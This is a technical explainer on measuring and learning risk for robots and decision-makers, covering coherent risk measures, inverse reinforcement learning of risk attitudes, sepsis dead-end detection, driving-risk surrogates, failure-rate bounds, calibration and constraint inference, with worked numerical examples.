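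The test of *f* is whether it gives back the true risk when someone puts it into the formula for R.

| Starting fortune | True risk | R from the seven averages | R from the fitted bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| $2 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| $3 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| $4 | 0.0625 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| $5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Both versions set the gambler with one dollar apart but give the other four nearly the same risk. The curve through the averages is too low for the two poorest gamblers and too high for the other three. It is still better than the variance, which makes the poorest gambler look the safest.

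An expert reading the curve would also find it odd that it scores a loss of $1 as 20 times as dangerous as a loss of $4. This happens because only gamblers with $4 or $5 can lose $4, and they were fairly safe to begin with. The curve reflects who tends to have each result rather than how harmful the result is. A planner that used the curve as a penalty could therefore lower its penalty by turning a small loss into a large one.

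The curve's shape also depends on the mix of starting fortunes. If half of the simulated runs began with $1 and the rest were spread evenly over the other fortunes, the average at a gain of 4 would rise from 0.24 to 0.38, even though the game would be the same. Two engineers with different logs could therefore show the expert different curves for the same problem.

### Why no curve of this kind can be exact

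More simulation would not fix these errors. Over four bets, the gamblers with $4 and $5 have identical distributions of winnings: each has a 1/16 chance of losing $4, a 1/4 chance of losing $2, a 3/8 chance of breaking even, a 1/4 chance of gaining $2 and a 1/16 chance of gaining $4. Losing $4 bankrupts only the gambler who started with $4, so their true risks are 0.0625 and 0. Any *f* that receives only the deviation must give both gamblers the same average score.

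That gap is small, but the one between $2 and $4 is bigger. No deviation is more than 1.5 times as likely from $2 as from $4 (the ratio is highest for a loss of $2, at 6/16 against 4/16). So if *f* is never negative, R for the gambler with $2 can be at most 1.5 times R for the gambler with $4, but the true ratio is 6. The bump is never negative, and neither is any other curve that can be read as a probability, so none of them can give the right values for both fortunes.

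Giving the curve the state as well as the deviation solves this problem. In this game, replacing the winnings with the money left at the end, *m* + B, is enough. The average of a curve that equals 1 at zero dollars and 0 everywhere else is then exactly p_k(m), the proportion of runs that end in bankruptcy. Replacing J(x) with a constant supplied by an expert, an option that Di Castro and colleagues mention, would not help here because J is already zero for every fortune.

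A designer could also leave out *f* and show the expert p_k(m) as a function of *m*. Its five values fall steadily from 0.625 to 0 as the gambler gets richer, which is easier to check than a bump-shaped curve over deviations. For the delivery robot, the expert would see a function of position, slope and weather. The expert can tell little about whether the ramp was icy from how far a run's return deviates from its mean.

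### What coherence requires

Di Castro and colleagues drew a wider conclusion from the bump, namely that a useful risk function need not be "coherent". The term comes from finance, where Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk. Let Z and W be random losses, and let ρ be a rule that turns a random loss into one number. The rule is coherent if it has these properties:

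- **Monotonicity:** if Z is never larger than W, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss *a* adds the same amount to the risk, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every loss by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z).
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(Z + W) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(W).

Some lists, including the one in the 2019 paper, use convexity instead of subadditivity. Convexity means that the risk of a weighted average of two losses is at most the same weighted average of their risks. If positive homogeneity holds, the two conditions are equivalent.

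*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains the conditions with an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the possible costs, and ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. If one robot costs at least as much as another in every circumstance, its deposit must be at least as large. An extra charge of $100 that is certain to occur raises the deposit by $100. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the figure by 100. Two robots together need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

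These conditions apply to ρ, which takes a whole distribution of outcomes, whereas the curve *f* takes a single number. In a footnote, Di Castro and colleagues state the conditions for *f* itself, and they then show that their fitted *f* is not convex. But only the straight line f(z) = z could meet all of the conditions, because translation invariance would require f(z + a) = f(z) + a and positive homogeneity would require f(0) = 0. With that line, R is the expected value of B − J, which is zero in every state. The square also fails to meet all of the conditions, so the bump's failure is not evidence about gambling in particular.

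No choice of *f* makes R coherent either. Adding a fixed amount to every return raises J by the same amount, so the deviations and R don't change. But coherence requires translation invariance, which means R would have to change by that amount. For some curves, adding the expected loss to R makes it coherent. For example, the expected loss plus the average shortfall below the mean return is coherent.

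CVaR, the average over the worst runs, is a coherent measure, and it ranked the gamblers backwards because it was applied to the money won. If we apply it to the money left, the average final fortune in the worst half of runs is $0, $0.50, $1.50, $2.50 and $3.50 for the five gamblers, which is the correct order. The gambling problem is therefore not evidence against coherent measures in general. Using the worst 10% of runs instead gives $0 for the three poorest gamblers, so it cannot separate them. The variance still ranks the gamblers backwards, since adding the starting fortune doesn't change it.

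The probability of bankruptcy is not coherent, but for a different reason. It violates positive homogeneity, which requires that doubling the stakes exactly double the risk. Suppose the gambler with $4 bets $2 at a time instead of $1. This is the same game as starting with $2 and betting $1, so the chance of bankruptcy rises sixfold, from 0.0625 to 0.375. Di Castro and colleagues were therefore right that a natural risk function can be incoherent, although the shape of their curve does not prove it.

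### Whether to insist on it

In finance, banks hold real capital against losses. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes measuring the downside of a financial position as a key issue for both regulators and financial institutions. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk, which is not subadditive, with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

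They want robotics to adopt similar standards and show what can go wrong without them. Suppose that four disturbances are equally likely, and that one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under them while another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher and is sometimes lower. But a robot that scores each controller by adding the variance of its cost to the mean gives the first 3.75 and the second 3.4375, so it picks the second, because the first controller's lower cost under one disturbance raises its variance by more than it reduces its mean.

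Value at risk fails more alarmingly. In their example, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The worst 30% of cases begins at a cost of 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises value at risk at that level will choose the second, despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion.

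Majumdar and Pavone add two conditions to the original four. If two losses always rise and fall together, combining them should not reduce the total risk, so their risks should add up. Two losses with the same distribution should also have the same risk, a condition called law invariance. The measures that satisfy all six conditions are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Researchers still use this family for robots, for example in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026).

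Law invariance is also why the gamblers with $4 and $5 must have the same risk when the outcome is money won. The condition is harmless only if the designer's chosen outcome includes everything relevant to the harm.

Some arguments against coherence are practical. Di Castro and colleagues object that optimising a coherent measure means solving a constrained problem that may differ from one measure to the next, whereas their own architecture accepts almost any *f*. That is convenient, but it also makes a harmful curve just as easy to use.

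Other objections concern particular conditions. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity always makes sense. They describe a humanoid robot with one cost for leaning over and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what comparing the joint risk with the two separate risks would mean. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe a weaker class, convex risk measures, that drops positive homogeneity. Under these measures, risk can more than double when the stakes double, as it does for the gambler.

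Any measure of the total return also misses when the gains and losses occur. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, explain that financial institutions care about this timing because of budgets and financing. They propose penalizing each period's reward for deviating from its planned target, with a loss function that the designer can choose, much as Di Castro and colleagues choose *f*. Under this penalty, a bank that knows in advance that it will lose money in January and earn it back in March has no risk. They say that what makes a risk measure accurate generally depends on the application.

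Monotonicity is the hardest of the four conditions to give up. An expert should reject any function that rates a plan as safer than another when it is worse in every circumstance, regardless of the data used to fit the function. Positive homogeneity is much easier to give up when losses can bankrupt or injure someone.

### Learning a person's risk measure from choices

Unlike the gambling problem, many decisions have no true risk against which to check a curve. For example, how much average speed a driver should give up to avoid a rare collision depends on that driver's attitude to risk. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) note in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people often cannot state this attitude precisely. Several methods therefore infer it from people's choices. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which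 infers someone's objective from their behaviour.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the person has a coherent risk measure. Every coherent risk measure provably equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, so learning the measure means finding that set. For a person who cares only about the average, the set contains only the true distribution, and for a person who always plans for the worst, it contains every distribution. For CVaR over the worst half of cases, it contains every distribution that at most doubles the probability of each outcome.

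The basic algorithm starts with all possible distributions and removes some after each observed action. If the action was the person's best choice, a linear program can calculate an upper limit on the risk the person saw in it. Any distribution that would put the expected cost above this limit cannot belong to the set. In a test with a simulated decision-maker and a known cost function, the remaining set closely matched the true one after about 20 observations.

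This algorithm was intractable for driving, which involves a sequence of decisions, so in their study of human drivers they fitted the set and the cost weights together by maximum likelihood. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car kept going, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Each driver provided one minute of data for fitting and another for testing.

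For all ten drivers, the model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral model did, by 2.6% to 22%. The largest improvement was for a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the leading car would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85. The smallest was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and seemed to care only about average outcomes.

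Singh and colleagues also checked whether the cost weights alone could explain the improvement. For the cautious driver, the two models had learned nearly the same weights, so the improvement came from the risk measure. The model still made mistakes with this driver, mainly by predicting braking too early when the cars were far apart. The researchers attributed these mistakes to slight overfitting and too little data.

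A driving instructor could check a result like "this person acts as if the car ahead brakes at least half the time", but couldn't tell from the fit whether the driver was being careful or had misjudged the odds. Nobody had told the drivers the probabilities, and they had only a few minutes to learn them. A robot that acts for this driver should perhaps respect the driver's caution, but it has no reason to copy a wrong estimate.

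Asking people to choose between gambles with stated probabilities largely avoids this confusion. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) design each question based on the previous answers. They prove that even random questions will eventually identify the right risk measure from a finite list of candidates, but in simulations the designed questions did so much faster. Their method assumes that people always answer according to their true attitude to risk.

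Liu and colleagues allow for mistakes, which they expect from people who are tired, unsure of their own preferences or nearly indifferent. One of their sample questions offers two portfolios, A and B. The worst possible loss is 13 units for A and 10 for B, but the loss at the 90% quantile is 9 for A and 9.5 for B. Someone should choose B if they judge by the worst case and A if they judge by the 90% quantile.

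The algorithm starts by treating every candidate measure as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the odds of the candidates that agree with the answer, relative to those that disagree, by e^κ, where κ is a learning rate. It then usually asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, but sometimes picks a pair at random to avoid settling too early. If κ = 1 and ten questions separate two candidates, a person whose answers fit one candidate eight times and the other twice produces odds of e^6, or about 400 to 1. If κ is too large, a few careless answers can produce false confidence.

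The proof that the method finds the right measure requires that the person's measure is on the list and that the better answer is always more likely than the worse one by some fixed margin. Similar candidates are hard to tell apart, so the list should contain clearly different types, such as cautious, moderate and aggressive drivers. It would be fairly natural to ask an expert to draw up this list.

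A learner that estimates the reward but ignores the risk measure can get both wrong. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated people who compare the possible actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Some of these simulated people followed prospect theory, a model from psychology in which losses count for more than gains and people give rare events too much weight. For them, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that also estimated the risk attitude. For those who did maximise expected utility, the simpler learner was better.

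Tung and colleagues' probability-weighting formula shows how the error arises. In their most risk-sensitive profile, a probability *p* has the weight exp(−√(−ln p)), so a 1% chance of a collision counts as about 12%. A learner that takes the 1% at face value has to treat a collision as about 12 times as bad as the person thinks it is to explain the person's choices. In a setting where collisions have a 50% chance, the same person would weight that chance at only 43%, so the learner would greatly overestimate their caution. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested this on real people.

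Once a method has uncovered such a habit, the designer has to decide whether the robot should share it. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) builds some protection against unwanted habits into the fit. The designer supplies a reference risk function, and the algorithm finds the closest function to it that makes the person's past decisions optimal and agrees with any pairwise comparisons they have made. It considers only monotone, convex functions, so it cannot learn a preference for an option that is worse in every circumstance. Liu and colleagues remove these restrictions because real preferences often violate them. Their wider class is better for predicting what a driver will do, but Li's restrictions are safer for a robot that acts on somebody's behalf. Li's method also lets an expert write down the reference function before fitting starts.

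## Estimating the probability of failure from recorded outcomes

The risk for a robot or a patient has to be estimated from a log that shows how each trajectory ended. The simplest estimate for a state is the proportion of trajectories through it that ended in failure. This works for states with hundreds of visits, but dangerous states usually have few. In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki gave a better method, which estimates the risk of a state from the risks of the states that can follow it.

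### A recursion for the risk of failure

In their definition, the risk ρ(x) is 1 in an error state and 0 in a state where the run has ended safely. In every other state, it is the average risk of the next state:

ρ(x) = Σ p(x′ | x) · ρ(x′),

where p(x′ | x) is the probability of moving from *x* to *x′* under the policy that produced the log. This has the form of a value function, so the algorithms that learn values from data can also learn risks.

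Suppose a hospital patient in a "normal" state goes home with probability 0.9 and becomes "strained" with probability 0.1. A strained patient dies with probability 0.5 and returns to normal with probability 0.5. The recursion gives two equations:

ρ(normal) = 0.1 · ρ(strained)

ρ(strained) = 0.5 + 0.5 · ρ(normal)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives ρ(normal) = 0.05 + 0.05 · ρ(normal), so the risk is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 for a normal patient and 0.526 for a strained one. These risks are slightly above 0.05 and 0.5 because some patients recover and then become strained again.

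The sum is not discounted. A discount of 0.9 per step would lower the normal patient's risk from 0.053 to 0.042, and the result would no longer be a probability.

The recursion can use incomplete records. If a patient's file ends after they return to normal, the recursion estimates the rest from the outcomes of other normal patients. This only works if the state includes everything relevant to the outcome. Suppose patients who have been strained once are frailer than new patients, but both groups appear as normal in the log. The recursion will then underestimate how many strained patients die, while a direct count would get this right.

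### Observed risk and lowest achievable risk

Now suppose strained patients can also receive a second treatment, under which they die with probability 0.2 and return to normal with probability 0.8. To find the lowest achievable risk, the recursion uses the treatment with the smallest risk in each state instead of averaging over the treatments the doctors chose. This gives a risk of 0.022 for a normal patient and 0.217 for a strained one.

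| Treatment of strained patients | Risk when normal | Risk when strained |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0.053 | 0.526 |
| Each treatment half the time | 0.037 | 0.374 |
| Always the second | 0.022 | 0.217 |

Every row gives a correct probability of death for the same patients. The observed risk, which is the risk under the doctors' actual behaviour, predicts how many will die if nothing changes. The lowest achievable risk shows how much changing treatment could help. An expert needs to know which of the two a number describes. For example, a nurse on a ward that uses only the first treatment has seen about half of all strained patients die, and would reasonably reject a risk of 0.217 as far too low.

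The lowest achievable risk is also harder to estimate. If the doctors gave the second treatment mostly to milder cases, it will look better in the log than it is, unless the state records how ill each patient was.

A classifier, which sorts examples into categories, can estimate the observed risk without the recursion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train one to predict the probability that a state-action pair leads to an unsafe state. Safe pairs are hard to identify because a pair that has not yet led to failure may still do so, so Zhang and Guo train the classifier to distinguish pairs in failed runs from pairs drawn from all runs. In four robot simulations, agents trained with these predictions did about as well as agents trained with a leading method that learns a model of its environment. The classifier's probabilities describe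 the behaviour in the data, so they cannot show that a better action would have prevented a failure.

All these methods need failures to learn from. Hospital records already contain them, but an agent that explores at random has to enter a dangerous state before it can label that state dangerous (García and Fernández, 2012, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*).

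### Dead-ends in intensive care

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the lowest achievable risk to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They looked for dead-ends, states from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. A dead-end has a lowest achievable risk of 1. The strained patient above is not in a dead-end, because that patient's lowest achievable risk is below 1. In their first test, a grid world, an agent that enters the dead-end zone drifts towards a "death gate" whatever action it chooses, though it may take many steps to get there.

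Their method trains three neural networks. One condenses a patient's measurements and treatments so far into a state, and the other two, the D-network and the R-network, use that state to estimate the chances of death and recovery. The D-network estimates values in a problem where death gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0, without discounting. Its output Q_D(s, a) is the value of giving treatment *a* in state *s* and the best available treatments afterwards. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, if this value is exact, −Q_D is the minimum probability of death after that treatment. It is the sum of three probabilities:

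- the patient dies at the next step;
- the patient enters a dead-end;
- the patient does neither but still dies later, despite the best treatment.

For a strained patient on the first treatment, these are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 × 0.022 = 0.011, for a total of 0.511.

The R-network instead uses a reward of +1 for recovery, so its output is the maximum probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, this probability is exactly 1 + Q_D, and a perfect D-network would make the R-network redundant. Both networks make errors on real data, and Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag only when both estimates pass their thresholds.

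They also propose a limit on how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

A treatment after which at least 80% of patients will die may therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time. The rule allows doctors to avoid dangerous treatments without knowing which treatment is best, which often can't be determined from hospital records. But it is lenient, because a strained patient could still receive the first treatment 48.9% of the time, although the second is much safer. In very bad states, the rule is impossible to follow. If there are only two options and each carries a 60% risk, each may be chosen at most 40% of the time. These limits add up to 80%, but the patient must always receive one of the two.

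The data came from 19,611 patients at a Boston hospital, 1,881 of whom died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements and sorted the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained the networks on 75% of the patients and tested them on 20%, including 282 who died.

A treatment was flagged red if the D-network estimated a minimum death probability of at least 25% and the R-network estimated a maximum recovery probability of at most 75%. The thresholds for a yellow flag were 15% and 85%. A patient's state was flagged using the median score over all 25 treatments, because the best score might result from an estimation error.

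| Hours before the record ends | Treatment flagged red, died | Treatment flagged red, survived | State flagged red, died | State flagged red, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The method flagged over 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed flagged red for eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

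Fatemi and colleagues describe the flagged 12% as treatments that reduced the patients' chances of survival. The table supports this less strongly than their wording suggests. At 24 hours, the method flagged nearly as many states as treatments, so in most of these cases the typical alternative probably looked about as dangerous as the treatment the patient got. The 48-hour row is based on fewer than eight patients who died.

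The false positive rate also applies to a single moment. A monitor on a ward would check every patient every four hours, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. A separate analysis covered first flags, red or yellow, with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 77 survived and 74 died. The researchers chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients, so the flag rates may look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

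In the same analysis, the estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The five best-rated treatments scored clearly higher than those the patients received. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that treatment choices may help push patients into dead-ends. However, doctors also raise doses because a patient is getting worse, and the study leaves separating these two causes to future work.

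The word "death" raises a similar difficulty. The final state of a patient who died was the last entry in the record, which sometimes came when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. A state that usually precedes such a decision will look like a dead-end even if further treatment might have worked.

The researchers say they did not test the method on data from another hospital or have clinicians investigate its suggestions about which treatments to avoid. They also did not check whether its accuracy depends on patients' demographics. They warn against reading even a red flag as a mathematical dead-end or using flags to refuse treatment.

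### Earlier warnings from whole distributions

Two years later, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single estimate for each treatment with an estimated distribution of outcomes. They applied CVaR to each distribution and added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the data. On records of 6,188 sepsis patients, the new method raised its first warning about ten hours earlier on average than the original method. It also had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.

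CVaR itself can hardly explain the better AUC. The D-network's outcome is either death or no death, so its distribution is determined by one number, the probability of death *p*. The average over the worst 10% of outcomes is *p* divided by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. A 3% risk becomes 30%, and every risk of 10% or more becomes 100%. This never ranks a lower-risk patient above a higher-risk one, so it cannot improve the ranking. The gain must come from more accurate estimates of *p*. Killian and colleagues found that the penalty and the distributions each raised the AUC to 0.77 when used alone.

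CVaR explains some of the earlier warnings, because multiplying every small risk by ten has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The warnings also came earlier for survivors. The researchers said that the method had not been thoroughly validated for use in real environments, and that they had begun applying it to healthcare problems with clinicians.

### Driving, where crashes are too rare to label

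The hospital's records contained one death for every ten patients, but crashes are much rarer in driving. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) reports about 1.3 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in the United States in 2018. Even a large American study of everyday driving over millions of miles captured only one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *Simulating the Unseen*). A crash record also doesn't show when the danger began, because the same label covers the last second and the uneventful minute before it.

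Traffic engineers therefore use surrogate measures, which they can calculate at any moment and which should be related to crashes. The best known is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 20 metres behind one travelling at 12, has a time to collision of 20/13, or about 1.5 seconds. The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. Under this assumption, a car following two metres behind another at the same speed never reaches it, so the measure gives no warning.

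Engineers also disagree about which value of a surrogate counts as dangerous. Li, Cao and colleagues note that many situations with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. They consider surrogates reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

PRISMA replaces the fixed assumption with recorded traffic. De Gelder and colleagues used 469,453 moments from video of American motorways to estimate how the speed of the leading car might change over the next five seconds. From each of about 10,000 starting situations, they simulated a following driver with random reaction times and braking strengths, and estimated how often the two cars collided. Interpolating between these situations is fast enough to estimate the crash probability in a moving car. For the example above, with 1.5 seconds to collision, the estimated probability is about 14%.

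An engineer can compare 14% with a limit, but not 1.5 seconds. However, the percentage depends on the simulated driver, and there is no true value to check it against. De Gelder and colleagues could only check that the risk changed in the expected direction, for example that it rose with closing speed and fell with a larger gap. It nearly always did, but they state that this test does not measure accuracy. The individual estimates are also rough, because the paper's stopping rule never requires more than ten simulated runs per situation, and a 14% estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Averaging over neighbouring situations reduces the error by an unknown amount.

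Some researchers use extreme value theory to connect surrogates to real crashes. They fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point of collision. The result depends on the shape of the curve in the region with almost no data.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), gives up on probabilities and learns only which of two moments is more dangerous. Their algorithm gets its comparisons from three sources:

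- **Time:** within a recorded crash or near-crash, a later moment is usually more dangerous than an earlier one.
- **Type of event:** a moment from a crash or near-crash is more dangerous than one from ordinary driving.
- **Physics:** a moment becomes more dangerous if someone edits the data to shrink the gap or raise the closing speed.

A neural network gives each moment a score R. For pairs in which the more dangerous moment is known, training raises the probability of ranking the pair correctly, 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ is the score of the more dangerous moment and R₂ is the score of the other. Another term in the training objective moves the scores at the moment of impact towards a fixed high value.

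This produced about 10,000 comparisons for each training run from only 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences, recorded in a study of 100 cars. The researchers tested the result on held-out sequences from the same study and on crashes from the larger American study, which was not used in training. In the table, discrimination is 100 minus the average false alarm rate (in per cent) at thresholds that catch 90% to 100% of dangerous events. The warning time is the longest average achieved while at least 90% of warnings were correct.

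| Risk score | Discrimination, 100 cars | Warning time, 100 cars | Discrimination, larger study | Warning time, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision in two dimensions | 80.1 | 3.29 s | 52.0 | 1.83 s |
| Time between two cars passing the same point | 84.0 | 2.94 s | 44.2 | 0.75 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a conflict | 83.9 | 3.45 s | 45.0 | 2.09 s |
| Spacing compared with normal traffic | 82.8 | 3.49 s | 76.5 | 2.63 s |
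| Learned from comparisons | 97.1 | 4.32 s | 85.9 | 5.96 s |

The learned score was better than the three hand-made measures on both datasets, by a wider margin on the unfamiliar one. Simulated driving could not replace the real events, since a network trained only on simulated comparisons scored about 20 for discrimination. However, adding those comparisons to a small amount of real data raised discrimination from 71 to about 84.

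These tests are easier than real driving because the safe sequences excluded any hard braking and, in the 100-car data, dangerous sequences outnumbered safe ones. If one sequence in 1,000 is dangerous, and a system catches 90% of those with a false alarm rate of 3%, only about 3% of its warnings will be correct. The learned score also has no units, so it can rank the delivery robot's ramp above its yard but cannot show whether either meets a limit of one fall in 100 runs.

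### How many clean runs are enough

Operators often have a log without a single failure and want to know what it proves. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the clean log leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For small *p*, the solution is close to

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A delivery robot with 150 clean runs on the ramp has therefore shown a fall rate below about 2%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run in the log fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the same claim takes roughly 47,000 runs.

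The numbers for driving are much larger. Li, Cao and colleagues report that the American traffic death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles. To show a lower rate from death-free miles alone, the maker of a self-driving system would need about 238 million of them, all driven with the same software.

A bound also takes much less data than an estimate. The relative error of a failure count is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so an estimate to within about 10% needs 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, seeing that many failures takes about a million runs.

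A risk function needs even more data, because it gives a separate number for each state. Thirty thousand clean runs in dry weather provide very little evidence about the risk in frost. If the site manager's map has 50 areas and each must be shown to be safe at the level of 1 in 10,000, the robot has to pass through each one 30,000 times without a failure, unless the engineers can justify pooling data from similar areas. Runs on the same morning with the same load are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

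Li, Cao and colleagues propose adding near misses to the training data, where a near miss is an event to which a model assigns a high crash probability. This gives the algorithm many more examples near the boundary between safe and dangerous. However, if the model underestimates the probability of some kind of accident, the new data will contain no near misses of that kind, and the error will persist.

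### Class imbalance and calibration

When failures are rare, a model can reach high accuracy by never predicting them. Predicting survival for every patient in the Boston data would be right 90% of the time, and predicting "no failure" on every run for a robot that fails once in 10,000 runs would be right 99.99% of the time. The signs of this problem, known as class imbalance, are a risk map with almost the same low value everywhere and failures that occur without warning. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so engineers should check what proportion of failures the model predicted.

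The usual remedy is to train the algorithm on a higher proportion of failures than the log contains. Fatemi and colleagues added two final steps from patients who died to every 62 steps drawn at random. If patients average ten steps, 62 random steps contain about 0.6 deaths, so the addition raises the share of deaths roughly fourfold.

This helps the network recognise danger but also distorts the probabilities. If each death of a strained patient on the first treatment appears four times in the data, the apparent chance of dying at the next step rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The recursion then gives a risk of 0.816 instead of 0.526 for a strained patient, and 0.082 instead of 0.053 for a normal one. The patients are still ranked correctly by risk, but both estimates are more than 50% too high.

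Zhang and Guo's method multiplies by the proportion of runs that fail. Suppose that 5% of runs fail and that a certain state-action pair is three times as common in failed runs as in runs overall. Its risk is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. If an engineer trains on equal numbers from both groups and forgets to multiply by 0.05, the result is 3, which the method caps at 1, so the expert would see a risk of 100% instead of 15%.

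A risk function is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies of failure, so that about 20% of runs from states scored 0.2 end in failure. To check this, an engineer groups states with similar scores and counts how many runs from each group fail. If 1,000 runs from states scored 0.05 produce 12 failures instead of about 50, the scores are too high. The AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on how the states are ranked, and dividing every score by four leaves the ranking unchanged. A badly calibrated function that ranks states well is good enough for deciding which patient to visit first, but not for enforcing a risk threshold of 1%.

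Counting recorded outcomes can check only the observed risk. At the Boston hospital's death rate, roughly nine in ten patients whose state was flagged red 24 hours before the end of the record died, although the threshold was a minimum death probability of 25%. Some were surely far past the threshold. For the others, either better treatment would have saved many or the networks' estimates were much too low. We can't tell which from the records, because those patients did not get the treatments the networks rated best.

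## Inferring risk from demonstrations and human feedback

A log of careful driving may contain no crashes and no notes about which moments were dangerous, but an engineer can still look at what the drivers avoided. If a shortcut would save five minutes and no experienced driver takes it, something is probably wrong with the shortcut. Constraint inference turns this reasoning into an algorithm. It infers an unstated limit from a known reward and recordings of people who respected that limit.

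### Limits that explain what experts avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that experts mostly, but not perfectly, pursue the reward. The probability of a permitted trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^(β·R(ξ)) / Z,

and a forbidden trajectory has probability 0. Z is the sum of e^(β·R) over all permitted trajectories, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how closely the expert follows the reward. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best possible ones.

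Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable. Suppose three routes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without limits, and 20 recorded runs all avoid the first. If the first route is forbidden, the other two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each recorded run is now twice as likely, so the 20 together are 2^20 (about a million) times as likely. Forbidding a route that appears in even one recording would make the likelihood zero. The best limit is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any recorded run.

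Taken alone, this rule forbids too much. A side street that an unrestricted driver would take in 2% of runs has a 67% chance of being absent from 20 recordings, but forbidding it still makes the recordings 1.5 times as likely. An algorithm that can choose any limit will forbid everything the experts didn't do. Scobee and Sastry suggest choosing from a library of plausible limits, penalising large ones, or adding small ones one at a time, and they take the last option. At each step, their algorithm forbids the state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when forbidding another would barely bring the predicted behaviour closer to the recordings. They prove that two such steps remove at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would remove, and that the guarantee never drops below 63% for longer sequences.

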